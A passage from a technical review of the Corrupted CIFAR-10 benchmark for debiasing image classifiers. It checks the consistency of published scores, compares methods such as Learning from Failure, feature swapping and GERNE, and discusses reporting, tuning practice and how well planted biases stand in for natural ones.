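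Their theory for two classes gives the size of the slowdown. Once the network has learned the cue, the training signal for the target shrinks to a fraction $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ of its normal strength, where $\lambda$ is the share of examples on which cue and target agree. This fraction is about 4% at $\lambda=0.99$. Their networks still learned the target perfectly in the end when given an unlimited supply of new examples, but Corrupted CIFAR-10 repeats the same 500 conflicting pictures in every pass.

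Qiu and colleagues argue that the two phases look more universal than they are because the cues in common benchmarks are far simpler than the targets. They did not test Corrupted CIFAR-10, but its corruptions are also far simpler than its targets. Debiasing methods that identify conflicting pictures by their high early loss may therefore work on it and fail on a dataset with a subtler bias.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified model of a network learns the shortcut faster than the target if the shortcut's signal is stronger than the target's, even after it is reduced to account for the examples on which the shortcut misleads. It is hard to use this result to make predictions about photographs because, as *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes, it is unclear what makes a feature of a natural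 image easy or hard to learn.

The preference also depends on the network. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found more shortcut bias in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and more in deeper models. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph. A standard network used only the digit and scored no better than chance on the photographs. Replacing its activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, could shift the preference to the photographs, but with enough training the networks again relied mainly on the digit.

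*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) found that small amounts of bias in training sometimes even raised accuracy on a fair test set. Comparing biased and unbiased training would reveal such a case, because the biased network would be more accurate.

### Reading the two test sets together

The third check needs no new training. As in the previous section, accuracy on the unbiased test set is $U=0.1A+0.9K$, where $A$ is the accuracy on aligned pictures and $K$ the accuracy on conflicting ones. At a ratio of 1% on the first set, the plain model scored 14.24% on conflicting pictures. If it got about 100% of the aligned ones right, $U$ should be $10+12.8=22.8$%, and the reported figure is 22.72%. The formula also applies to newer work with the same design, such as that of De Moura Matos and colleagues, whose test data are 10%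 aligned.

Turned around, the formula gives the aligned accuracy that a pair of published scores implies:

$$A=10\,U-9\,K$$

For a plain model trained on strongly biased data, the result should be close to 100%. Nam and colleagues' scores give 98% to 99% for both sets at ratios of 5%, 2% and 1%. At 0.5%, they give 85% for the first set and 84% for the second, although a larger share of aligned training pictures should have made the aligned test pictures easier. The two scores at that ratio probably come from different runs or different test pictures.

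### Separating a stronger cue from a less legible object

Nam and colleagues also varied the severity of the corruptions at a conflict ratio of 1%. The table gives the plain model's accuracy in percent at each of the four severity levels, and the aligned accuracy implied by the formula.

| Level | First set: unbiased | First set: conflicting | Implied aligned | Second set: unbiased | Second set: conflicting | Implied aligned |
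|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.37 | 44.23 | −44 | 32.00 | 30.56 | 45 |
| 2 | 29.30 | 28.47 | 37 | 27.62 | 24.70 | 54 |
| 3 | 26.44 | 21.71 | 69 | 22.14 | 19.77 | 43 |
| 4 | 22.72 | 14.24 | 99 | 20.71 | 12.11 | 98 |

Only level 4 passes the check. Chance can't explain why the other rows fail, because the formula holds exactly for averages over several runs if both scores come from the same networks and test pictures. Accuracy clearly falls as severity rises, since all four columns of scores show it, but the size of the fall is uncertain. On the first set, the unbiased score drops by 12.65 points, while the drop in the conflicting score implies a drop of about 27.

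This drop could come from a stronger bias or from the object becoming harder to make out. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing".

The unbiased training run from the first check measures this second effect. Its accuracy is a ceiling: the score the network reaches at that severity when the corruption carries no information about the class. Nam and colleagues report a ceiling of 80.00%, for level 4 only. Two invented values for level 1 show how much depends on the missing figure:

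| Ceiling at level 1 (invented) | Gap to the ceiling at level 1 | Gap at level 4 | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54.6 | 57.3 | 2.7 |
| 82% | 46.6 | 57.3 | 10.7 |

The published scores are consistent with both cases. In the first, the ceiling falls by 10 points, so most of the 12.65-point drop comes from the images being harder to make out. In the second, the ceiling falls by only 2 points, so most of the drop comes from a stronger bias.

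A comparison across conflict ratios also needs a ceiling, though one is enough if the severity stays the same. In *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) trained a plain model on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at six ratios, and its accuracy rose from 22.26% at a ratio of 0.5% to 67.57% at 20%. Their results table has no ceiling, so we can't tell whether the bias at 20% still lowered accuracy a lot or hardly at all. On Colored MNIST at 10% and 20%, the plain model beat all the debiasing methods they tried, and they conclude that the bias was probably no longer easier to learn than the digit.

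Measuring the ceiling at every severity takes little compute because the pictures are small. Four severities with three runs each, with and without the bias, require training a small network 24 times. A builder can then choose a severity at which the ceiling is still high and the biased network falls far below it, which leaves a debiasing method plenty of room to improve.

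## Comparing debiasing methods on the dataset

When a plain model scores far below its unbiased ceiling, researchers can measure how much of the lost accuracy a debiasing method recovers. Nearly all the methods tried on Corrupted CIFAR-10 make the few conflicting pictures count for more during training. Some use a corruption label for every training picture, while others infer which pictures conflict. Published scores at a conflict ratio of 1% range from about 14% to 51%, but much of that spread comes from differences between the experiments.

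### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure, by Nam and colleagues, uses no corruption labels. Since a network learns the corruption before the object, the pictures that a strongly biased network gets wrong are probably the conflicting ones. The method therefore trains a biased network and a debiased network simultaneously on the same batches.

The biased network should learn the corruption and nothing else. Its loss is the generalized cross-entropy,

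$$\text{GCE}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the true class and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $q$, the gradient, which determines how far a picture changes the weights, is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^{\,q}$. Nam and colleagues took $q=0.7$ from the paper that introduced the loss. A picture predicted at 0.9 then keeps 0.93 of its ordinary gradient, and one predicted at 0.1 keeps 0.20. A truck in frost, to which a network that knows only the corruption gives a probability of about 0.001, keeps less than 0.01. The network thus learns from the pictures it already finds easy and almost ignores the rest.

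The debiased network uses ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but multiplies each picture's loss by its relative difficulty:

$$W=\frac{\text{CE}_B}{\text{CE}_B+\text{CE}_D}$$

Here $\text{CE}_B$ and $\text{CE}_D$ are the biased and debiased networks' cross-entropy losses on the picture. If $\text{CE}_B$ is 3.0 and $\text{CE}_D$ is 1.0, the weight is 0.75.

Suppose 1% of the training images conflict with the bias. The biased network has learned only the pairing of class and corruption, while the debiased network still guesses and has a loss of 2.30 on every image. A frog in frost fits the pairing, so the biased network's loss on it is 0.01 and its weight is 0.004. A truck in frost conflicts with the pairing, so the biased network's loss on it is 6.80 and its weight is 0.75. Each conflicting image therefore counts as much as about 170 aligned ones, and the conflicting 1% of the data carries about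 63% of the total weight.

The scheme fails if the biased network memorizes the conflicting pictures. If its loss on the truck fell to 0.1 while the debiased network was still guessing, the truck's weight would drop from 0.75 to 0.04. To test how much the generalized loss matters, Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead. On the first set at a ratio of 1%, the method then scored 25.15% instead of 41.37%, little better than the plain model's 22.72%. Results on the second set were almost the same (22.90% against 41.29%).

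The weighting rule matters too. RUBi, an earlier method, uses the biased network's output to mask the other network's predictions. On Colored MNIST, switching to RUBi's rule lowered accuracy at 1% from 74.01% to 52.41%, compared with 50.34% for the plain model.

### Swapping features between pictures

Reweighting cannot make the conflicting pictures more varied, and variety mattered more than repetition in the experiment by Lee and colleagues described earlier. The network scored 36.66% with about two varied conflicting pictures per batch, but 33.08% with 128 per batch from a small pool of 442, each of which it saw about 50 times in every pass through the data. With 128 per batch from a more varied pool of 2,242, it saw each picture about ten times per pass and scored 46.99%.

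Nobody can collect more conflicting pictures for a fixed dataset, but the aligned pictures show thousands of different frogs and ships. Lee and colleagues' method, which later papers call DFA, recombines them inside the network:

1. One encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers $z_i$, meant to describe the object, and another turns it into a list $z_b$, meant to describe the corruption.
2. Two classifiers each receive both lists joined together. The corruption classifier trains with generalized cross-entropy and the object classifier with cross-entropy weighted by relative difficulty, as in Learning from Failure. The object classifier's errors do not change the corruption encoder, and the corruption classifier's errors do not change the object encoder.
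3. After 10,000 training steps, the program also shuffles the lists $z_b$ among the pictures in each batch, so that the features of a frog in frost may join the corruption features of a ship in fog. Both classifiers train on these combinations as well.

The loss for the shuffled combinations is

$$L_{\text{swap}}=W\cdot\text{CE}\big(C_i([z_i;\tilde z_b]),\,y\big)+\lambda\cdot\text{GCE}\big(C_b([z_i;\tilde z_b]),\,\tilde y\big)$$

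where $C_i$ and $C_b$ are the object and corruption classifiers, $\tilde z_b$ is the corruption list from another picture, $y$ is the class of the picture that supplied $z_i$, $\tilde y$ is the class of the one that supplied $\tilde z_b$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. In the example, the object classifier has to answer "frog" and the corruption classifier "ship".

The delay gives the encoders time to separate the two kinds of information. Lee and colleagues checked the separation on a model trained at a ratio of 1%. The object classifier scored 35.63% with each picture's own corruption list and 35.14% with another picture's, so it hardly relied on that list. But the corruption classifier named the corruption correctly only about three quarters of the time, while networks trained specifically for that task reached 98% on Nam and colleagues' sets.

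Feature swapping improved modestly on Learning from Failure. On the random-draw set, it added 1.4, 3.4, 1.9 and 0.9 points at ratios of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%.

### Scores with and without corruption labels

Nam and colleagues compared Learning from Failure with three older methods that use extra information about the bias. HEX needs no corruption labels but assumes that the bias is a matter of texture, so it computes simple texture statistics and removes whatever correlates with them from the network's internal features. REPAIR uses the corruption labels to reweight the training pictures so that the network's features reveal as little as possible about the corruption. Group DRO uses the labels to divide the data into the 100 combinations of class and corruption, then minimizes the highest loss among them.

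The table gives accuracy in percent on the unbiased test set for the first set. All the networks are ResNet-20s, and each score is the average of three runs.

| Method | Help with the bias | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | None | 17.93 | 22.72 | 30.21 | 45.24 |
| HEX | Assumes texture | 15.39 | 16.62 | 17.81 | 21.74 |
| REPAIR | Labels | 26.26 | 32.42 | 37.89 | 48.74 |
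| Group DRO | Labels | 29.26 | 32.11 | 40.19 | 53.15 |
| Learning from Failure | None | 31.66 | 41.37 | 49.43 | 59.95 |

On the first set, Learning from Failure has the highest accuracy at every ratio, although two of the other methods use information that it doesn't. At 1% it recovers about a third of the 57-point gap between the plain model and the ceiling of 80.00%. Its lead is much smaller on the second set, which consists mostly of noise and blur. It scored 41.29% there at 1%, against 39.57% for Group DRO, and at 0.5% Group DRO was slightly ahead (34.25% against 34.11%).

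The unbiased score hides how each method got there. Applying the formula $A=10\,U-9\,K$ from the previous section to the scores at 1% gives each method's accuracy on aligned pictures:

| Method | Conflicting pictures (%) | Aligned pictures, implied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 14.24 | 99 |
| HEX | 8.37 | 91 |
| REPAIR | 33.05 | 27 |
| Group DRO | 28.04 | 69 |
| Learning from Failure | 39.55 | 58 |

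HEX still relies on the corruption, since it gets 91% of the aligned pictures right and does worse than chance on the conflicting ones. It assumes that the bias is in the texture, which doesn't seem to fit a bias that includes fog, contrast and saturation. Learning from Failure gains 25 points of accuracy on conflicting pictures but loses 41 on aligned ones. An 18-point gap remains between the two, so it still uses the corruption to some extent.

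REPAIR does worse on aligned pictures than on conflicting ones, which means it has overcorrected. Its network seems to avoid the class associated with the corruption, even when that class is right. This happens at all four ratios and on both sets. Reporting only conflicting accuracy would hide this and make REPAIR look five points better than Group DRO, although their unbiased scores are nearly equal.

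Severity also changes the ranking. On the first set, Group DRO beat REPAIR by 12 points on the unbiased test set at the mildest of the four severities (49.62% against 37.73%), but the two tied at the strongest. The size of that lead is uncertain because the unbiased and conflicting scores at the mild severities contradict each other, as the previous section showed for the plain model.

Later experiments got much more out of the corruption labels, so these results don't show that the labels are useless. Group DRO optimizes for the worst combination of class and corruption, which an average over all 100 combinations doesn't measure. And with only five or six training pictures in each conflicting combination, a network can memorize the worst group without learning to recognize it.

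### Results from 2025 and 2026

One of them is GERNE, which Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, built on a comparison between two batches. The biased batch has the same mix of corruptions as the training set. The less biased batch moves part of the way, by a fraction $c$, towards an even mix. GERNE computes the loss on both and extrapolates beyond the less biased one:

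$$L_{\text{ext}}=L_{lb}+\beta\,(L_{lb}-L_b)$$

Here $L_b$ is the loss on the biased batch, $L_{lb}$ is the loss on the less biased one, and $\beta$ sets how far to extrapolate. On average, this has the same effect as training on batches in which a given corruption makes up a share

$$p_{\text{ext}}=\alpha+c\,(\beta+1)\left(\tfrac{1}{10}-\alpha\right)$$

of each class, where $\alpha$ is its share in the training set. At a conflict ratio of 1%, the paired corruption has $\alpha=0.99$. With $c=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the recommended starting point, its share becomes exactly 10%, as in a balanced dataset. With $\beta=1.2$ it falls to about 1%, so the pairing nearly disappears from training and each of the other nine corruptions takes 11%. The share would turn negative just above $\beta=1.22$, and in a similar experiment on Colored MNIST training diverged beyond that limit.

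When there are no corruption labels, GERNE first trains a plain model, then treats the pictures with the lowest predicted probability in each class as conflicting. The cutoff matters a lot. On Colored MNIST at a ratio of 0.5%, a strict cutoff selected 28 of the 249 conflicting pictures in the training set and no others. A cutoff of 1% of each class selected more than twice as many pictures as there were conflicting ones, and fewer than 40% of those were conflicting.

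The next table gives unbiased accuracy in percent. Its figures for older methods match those that Lee and colleagues also report for the random-draw set, apart from copying errors discussed below. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a plain model, then a second one with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. LC (logit correction) adjusts the network's raw scores before they become probabilities.

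| Method | Labels in training | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | No | 23.08 | 25.82 | 30.06 | 39.42 |
| JTT | No | 24.73 | 26.90 | 33.40 | 42.20 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 28.57 | 33.07 | 39.91 | 50.27 |
| Feature swapping | No | 29.95 | 36.49 | 41.78 | 51.13 |
| LC | No | 34.56 | 37.34 | 47.81 | 54.55 |
| GERNE | No | 39.90 | 45.60 | 50.19 | 56.53 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 33.44 | 38.30 | 45.81 | 57.32 |
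| Balanced resampling | Yes | 45.10 | 50.08 | 54.85 | 62.16 |
| GERNE | Yes | 45.34 | 50.84 | 55.51 | 62.40 |

Balanced resampling, the simplest way to use the labels, draws every combination of class and corruption equally often. It comes within a point of GERNE at all four ratios, so nearly all the benefit in the labelled case comes from balancing, and extrapolation adds little.

The resampling score is also hard to reconcile with older work. At 1%, Lee and colleagues' network got 33.08% with conflicting pictures filling half of each batch, while the resampling run of Asaad and colleagues got 50.08% with conflicting pictures filling nine tenths. The difference in batches may explain part of the gap. The teams also used different optimizers, and only Asaad and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes memorization harder. The gap of 17 points between two versions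 of one simple baseline is larger than most of the differences that papers attribute to their methods.

BISE, the subnetwork method of De Moura Matos and colleagues, attaches a switch to each filter of a fully trained plain model without changing the original weights. It trains the switches on a balanced loss, plus a penalty on how much information about the corruption an added classifier can extract from the remaining features. At a ratio of 1%, BISE removed 92% of the network's parameters.

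| Version | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 22.03 | 26.89 | 33.42 | 47.18 |
| Subnetwork, weights unchanged | 21.94 | 23.14 | 42.80 | 55.38 |
| Subnetwork, further training | 34.18 | 42.44 | 50.53 | 57.22 |

The subnetwork with unchanged weights was worse than the plain model at the two lowest ratios, and at 1% its standard deviation over three runs was 11.4 points. Further training on the biased data, again with the balanced loss, made it much better and more stable. Its scores were then the highest in De Moura Matos and colleagues' own comparison, but they did not include GERNE, which did better at 1% even without labels.

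Their networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, and their plain model at 5% scored 7.8 points higher than Lee and colleagues' plain ResNet-18. At 5%, the retrained subnetwork gained 10.0 points over its own plain model. Learning from Failure gained 10.9 in Lee and colleagues' experiments, though its final score was seven points lower. At 1%, the subnetwork gained 15.6 points, while Learning from Failure gained 7.3.

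Pretraining can remove the need for a debiasing method. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that most debiasing methods tested on UrbanCars, a different dataset, did worse than a simple classifier trained on the same frozen CLIP features without debiasing.

Other recent methods lack a comparable score. *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) addresses the memorization problem in Learning from Failure. It trains a single image generator on the biased data, with the class label as an input, and uses it to produce 1,000 new pictures per class. Because nearly all of the training pictures follow the bias, the generated ones do too. A biased network trained only on the generated pictures has no real conflicting pictures to memorize.

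The team then uses this network either to replace the biased network in Learning from Failure or to sort the real pictures for Group DRO, where those it misclassifies at an unusually high loss count as conflicting. The March 2025 version of the paper tests both variants on four other benchmarks. The closest result to Corrupted CIFAR-10 is for ordinary, unbiased CIFAR-10, where the two variants scored 84.16% and 83.87% against 83.26% for a plain ResNet-18. The method therefore seems to do no harm when there is no bias to correct, but this result is weak evidence about its rank on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The method is also slow, since the generator took about 14 hours to train on 19,200 pictures.

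### One method, several scores

Learning from Failure has at least three published scores at a conflict ratio of 0.5%. Nam and colleagues got 31.66% on the first set with a ResNet-20. Lee and colleagues reran the method with a ResNet-18, a much larger network despite having fewer layers, and got 33.95% on the same set of corruptions and 28.57% on the random-draw set.

The first two figures are compatible, because the rerun had a standard deviation of 3.97 points over three runs. The third differs from the second by 5.4 points. This difference more likely comes from the dataset, since the gap is eight to eleven points at the other ratios. Feature swapping, also with a ResNet-18, scored 36.89% on the first set at 0.5%. That is 5.2 points above Nam and colleagues' 31.66%, but the gain is only 2.9 points in Lee and colleagues' own runs, and three runs with that much spread cannot establish even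 the smaller gain.

Sometimes one paper gives two different scores for what appears to be the same experiment. In Lee and colleagues' main results, feature swapping scores 36.49% at a ratio of 1%. In their ablation study, which removes parts of the method one by one, the complete method scores 52.31% at the same ratio. The mismatch is in both the conference paper and the later preprint. It seems confined to this one number, because the plain model's scores match between the main results and the ablation study, as do the complete method's scores on the other datasets.

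The lower figure, 36.49%, is the one to cite. A score of 52.31% at a ratio of 1% would be higher than the method's own result at 5%, where it had five times as many conflicting pictures to learn from. The check on swapped features, also at 1%, gave 35.63%, which is close to 36.49%. In the ablation, delaying the swaps until the encoders have separated the features adds 3.7 points if the final score is 36.49%, and 19.5 points if it is 52.31%.

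Copying figures from earlier papers adds further errors. Asaad and colleagues list the plain model at 28.52% at 1%, while Lee and colleagues report 25.82%. Both give a standard deviation of 0.33, so somebody probably swapped two digits. This changes how JTT, at 26.90%, compares with the plain model: it is about a point better using the original figure, but worse using the copied one. De Moura Matos and colleagues' figures for most older methods match those of Lee and colleagues, but they list EnD, a method that uses corruption labels, at 36.57% at 5%, while Lee and colleagues report 40.26%. The lower figure may come from a different run.

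Papers also report the conflict ratio in different ways. Nam and colleagues list the share of aligned pictures, so their row for 99.0 corresponds to Lee and colleagues' row for 1.0. De Moura Matos and colleagues use $\rho$ for the aligned share, while *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* uses it for the conflicting share.

### Tuning and stopping

Researchers use a score to choose each method's settings and when to stop training. As the section on building the dataset explained, a tuning set drawn from the biased training data favours models that use the shortcut. Researchers have dealt with this by fixing the settings in advance, tuning on pictures with known corruptions, or tuning on the test set.

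Nam and colleagues kept most of their method's settings fixed. They trained for 200 epochs, kept $q$ at its published value, and designed a weighting rule with no settings of its own. They treated REPAIR more favourably by reporting the best result among its four variants.

Lee and colleagues change their settings with the conflict ratio. They set the weights on two parts of the loss to 5 at ratios of 1% and 2%, and to 1 at ratios of 0.5% and 5%. The learning rate at 0.5% is half the rate at the other ratios. A user who does not know the bias does not know the conflict ratio either, so could not tell which settings to use.

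Tuning on the test set inflates scores even if the method is worthless, because it selects the luckiest run. If a score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will be about three points above the average, which is as much as feature swapping gained over Learning from Failure. Testing the network after every pass through the data and reporting the highest score inflates results in the same way. Asaad and colleagues tuned $\beta$ on test accuracy in a Colored MNIST experiment to study how the best value depends on the cutoff. That is a reasonable way to study a setting, but the resulting accuracy is an upper limit on what a user without test labels could expect.

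Tuning on a set with corruption labels is more defensible, but it is still a form of supervision. Suppose a method without labels is trained on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1% and tuned on 1,000 balanced pictures. The tuning set has 900 conflicting pictures, while the whole training set has 500. A competing method could fairly train on those 900 pictures, and it might well do better, given how much variety helps.

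Experiments on other datasets show how much the validation set can affect worst-group accuracy. De Moura Matos and colleagues' subnetwork for detecting toxic comments reached 80.4% on its worst group when they used a validation set to choose which version to keep, and 67.9% when they kept the last one. GERNE's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, fell from 86.28% to 74.24% when the validation set had no bias labels. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, De Moura Matos and colleagues report results only for the last version of the subnetwork, so they did not use validation to choose it.

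Ciranni and colleagues use no validation set for debiasing. They argue that in practice nobody can guarantee how strong the bias is in the held-out pictures, and that stopping training based on a biased score may make the model worse. *BiasEdit* (2026) instead edits training pictures to create examples that conflict with the bias, which can then serve as a tuning set when the real bias is unknown. This depends on the program identifying the right bias to edit. The experimenter already knows the bias in Corrupted CIFAR-10, so a test of such a method on this dataset should let the program find the corruptions by itself.

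### What to report with a debiasing score

A reader can compare a new score with older ones if the paper gives the following details:

- The version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, with the list of corruptions, the class paired with each, the severity parameters, and the number of aligned and conflicting pictures at each ratio.
- The network, its starting weights, the optimizer, the weight decay and the length of training.
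- The plain model's score and the unbiased ceiling, both from the same code as the new method. Balanced resampling belongs there too if the method uses corruption labels.
- Where the method used corruption labels: in training, in tuning, in deciding when to stop, or nowhere.
- How the authors chose each setting, on which pictures, and whether any setting changes with the conflict ratio. Rival methods should get the same amount of tuning.
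- Whether the score comes from the last pass through the data or from a selected one, and what selected it.
- Accuracy on aligned and on conflicting pictures separately, along with the unbiased score.
- The number of runs and their spread. Three runs are too few to support a claim of two or three points when the standard deviation is about that large.
- The origin of every copied figure, after a check against the paper that first reported it.

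## Judging whether results carry over to natural biases

Debiasing methods are meant for biases that nobody planned, such as a bird class where many photographs include a feeder. Learning from Failure improved accuracy on two collections of ordinary photographs as well as on Corrupted CIFAR-10, but teams that reran it got smaller gains or none. Methods also rank differently from one dataset to the next, so a good score on Corrupted CIFAR-10 is only weak evidence that a method will help with a natural bias.

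### What a planted bias makes possible

An experimenter who plants a corruption bias knows what it is, can set its strength, doesn't need anyone to label pictures, and can measure the best achievable performance. Natural datasets offer little of this control. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, blond men make up only 0.86% of the training pictures, so an experimenter who wanted a weaker link between hair colour and gender would have to find more of them or discard other pictures. Two of the three case studies in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) use planted correlations because datasets with several levels of correlation are hard to build any other way. The third uses medical pictures of skin lesions, where the cues are artifacts of how the pictures were taken, and it lacks one of the test sets that the planted versions have.

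Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) criticize the standard benchmarks but accept this argument. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* recommends both realistic datasets and datasets that let the experimenter control the number and strength of the biases.

### Snow in the air and snow on the ground

The snow corruption covers the animal and the background alike. In ordinary photographs, the snow that misleads a classifier usually lies on the ground.

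The best-known example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. On 60 further pictures, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise. The experimenters planted this bias, though people often cite it as a natural one. They picked 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and they trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of a pretrained network. They wanted a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing which parts of the pictures the classifier relied on, and 25 did so afterwards. The experiment is evidence about explanations, but it doesn't show how often networks learn such a rule from data that wasn't picked to teach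 it.

Snow does accompany some classes in ImageNet. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) lists it as a known spurious feature of dogsleds, skis, shovels and mountain tents. This snow differs from the corruption in ways that matter for a debiasing method:

- Snow on the ground leaves the dogsled's own pixels alone, while generated snow also makes the object harder to see.
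- Ground snow occupies a region, so a method that covers the background can remove it. Covering the background would not help with generated snow.
- Dogsleds really do travel on snow. A classifier that uses it as one clue among several will often be right, so removing the clue can lower accuracy in ordinary use. Generated snow on airplanes carries no such information outside the dataset.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues that trigger a class even when its object is absent. They split each class's internal features into components, and people checked which components responded to something other than the object. This identified 322 such cues in 233 classes. Bird feeders, for example, make classifiers predict "hummingbird" when the only animal in the picture is a bee. A feeder is visible in about 15% of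 the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%, whereas an artificial bias with a conflict ratio of 1% puts the paired corruption in 99% of a class's training pictures.

### How much of a real dataset is biased

Kuang and colleagues argue that the standard benchmarks contain far more bias than real data. They compare the two by the magnitude and prevalence introduced in the section on building a biased dataset. For pictures with bias value $a$ (frost, for instance), the magnitude is

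$$\rho_a=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid a)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the dataset and $P(y\mid a)$ is its share among pictures with the value $a$. The magnitude is 0 if frost is unrelated to the classes. In Corrupted CIFAR-10 it is about 3.8 at a conflict ratio of 1%, and it is infinite if there are no conflicting pictures.

Prevalence adds up the shares of the bias values whose magnitude is above a threshold $\theta$:

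$$\text{Prv}=\sum_{a:\,\rho_a>\theta}P(a)$$

With a threshold of 0.1, the standard benchmarks have a prevalence of 1, compared with 0.08 for COCO, a large collection of web photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men, and 0.15 for COMPAS, a table of risk scores for people convicted of crimes.

Part of the explanation is that classes and cues are rarely equally common in real data. Suppose a dataset has 100 foxes and 900 dogs, and that frost covers 91 foxes and 9 dogs while fog covers the other 9 foxes and 891 dogs. Frost raises the chance of a fox from 10% to 91%, a magnitude of 1.85. Fog raises the chance of a dog only from 90% to 99%, a magnitude of 0.14. Both corruptions are closely paired with a class, but only the rarer one, frost, is much help in predicting the class. Kuang and colleagues prove for two classes that the gap between the two magnitudes grows as the split becomes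 more uneven.

The hummingbird example is consistent with this. About 195 of the 1.28 million training images show a feeder, or about 0.015%.

The measurements are weak evidence for a claim about natural images. COCO is the only collection of photographs among the low-prevalence examples, and it contributes one pair of attributes. The others, including two further datasets on income and credit, are tables about people. Kuang and colleagues concede that heavy make-up and gender in CelebA form the same diagonal pattern as the benchmarks. The measure also covers only one cue at a time, so a dataset with hundreds of rare cues could have a low prevalence for each and still mislead a network on many pictures.

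### When the bias is rare, weak or absent

Kuang and colleagues also tested the rare and weak biases they propose. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of four versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10 that they built, including the standard design and an unbiased one. The table gives percent accuracy on a balanced test set, averaged over three runs. "Shuffled" refers to their addition to the two methods, explained below.

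| Bias in the training data | Plain model | Learning from Failure | The same, shuffled | Feature swapping | The same, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, all ten corruptions (98% of each from one class) | 35.4 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 39.5 | 42.8 |
| Strong, one corruption only | 65.1 | 54.2 | 63.1 | 54.5 | 61.6 |
| Weak, all ten corruptions (50% of each from one class) | 64.3 | 55.4 | 62.8 | 56.1 | 62.0 |
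| None | 67.9 | 52.0 | 57.3 | 58.5 | 64.6 |

Both methods help only in the top row, the standard design. In the next two rows, the plain model is already within four points of the unbiased ceiling of 67.9%, so even a perfect method could gain little, and both methods lose 8 to 11 points. With no bias, Learning from Failure loses 16 points.

The drop in performance comes from pictures that carry no biased corruption. The biased network is supposed to learn only the shortcut, but these pictures don't contain one, so it reduces its training loss on them by learning the objects. The weighting rule treats a low training loss as a sign that a picture is bias-aligned, so it gives these pictures little weight. The debiased network then learns least from the pictures that show the objects without a misleading cue.

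As a remedy, Kuang and colleagues cut each picture into squares and shuffle them before passing it to the biased network. This destroys the object's shape but leaves the corruption recognizable. Shuffling recovers much of the loss, but the plain model still does better in the last three rows of the table, and Kuang and colleagues call the performance "far from satisfactory".

The remedy's benefit also depends on the size of the squares. With a single biased corruption, squares of 8 pixels raised Learning from Failure from 54.2% to 63.1%, while squares of 2, 4 and 16 pixels gave between 53.7% and 55.4%.

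Kuang and colleagues class the weak bias as low in prevalence, which is misleading because its magnitude is about 0.37 for every corruption. At the threshold of 0.1 that they apply to COCO, its prevalence would be 1. It tests a weak bias that affects every picture, and only the version with a single biased corruption tests a rare one.

### Several biases at once

Corrupted CIFAR-10 has one planted bias, but in a photograph the background, pose and camera can all be correlated with the class. Shrestha and colleagues built Biased MNIST to test what happens with several biases at once. Each picture is a grid of nine cells with a handwritten digit in one of them. Seven properties are correlated with the digit, including its colour, the background colour, the texture and the shapes in the other cells. Each property takes the value paired with the digit 70% of the time.

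Several properties with 70% links can together form a strong shortcut, even though each link is much weaker than one of 99%. If the seven properties vary independently, a network that took a vote among them would be right about 97% of the time.

The results reversed the order of the methods. The table gives unbiased accuracy in percent.

| Method | Bias labels | CelebA hair colour | Biased MNIST |
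|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | No | 80.3 | 42.0 |
| Group upweighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 77.8 | 56.6 |

Group upweighting gives more weight to rare combinations of class and bias. Both this method and Group DRO made the network rely less on the bias they had labels for, but the network kept using the other six. Labelling all seven doesn't solve the problem. Seven properties with ten values each make ten million combinations, far more than there are pictures, and Group DRO got worse as the number of labelled biases grew.

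This objection applies to testing on one bias, and tests with corruptions could meet it by adding another. An experimenter can add a coloured border or a second object to each picture and tie that to the class as well. UrbanCars, a synthetic dataset that *Sebra* (2025) uses alongside CelebA and ImageNet, already has two biases. It ties the type of car to both the background and another object in the scene, and researchers report how much accuracy falls when each cue is missing and when both are.

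### Gains on photographs

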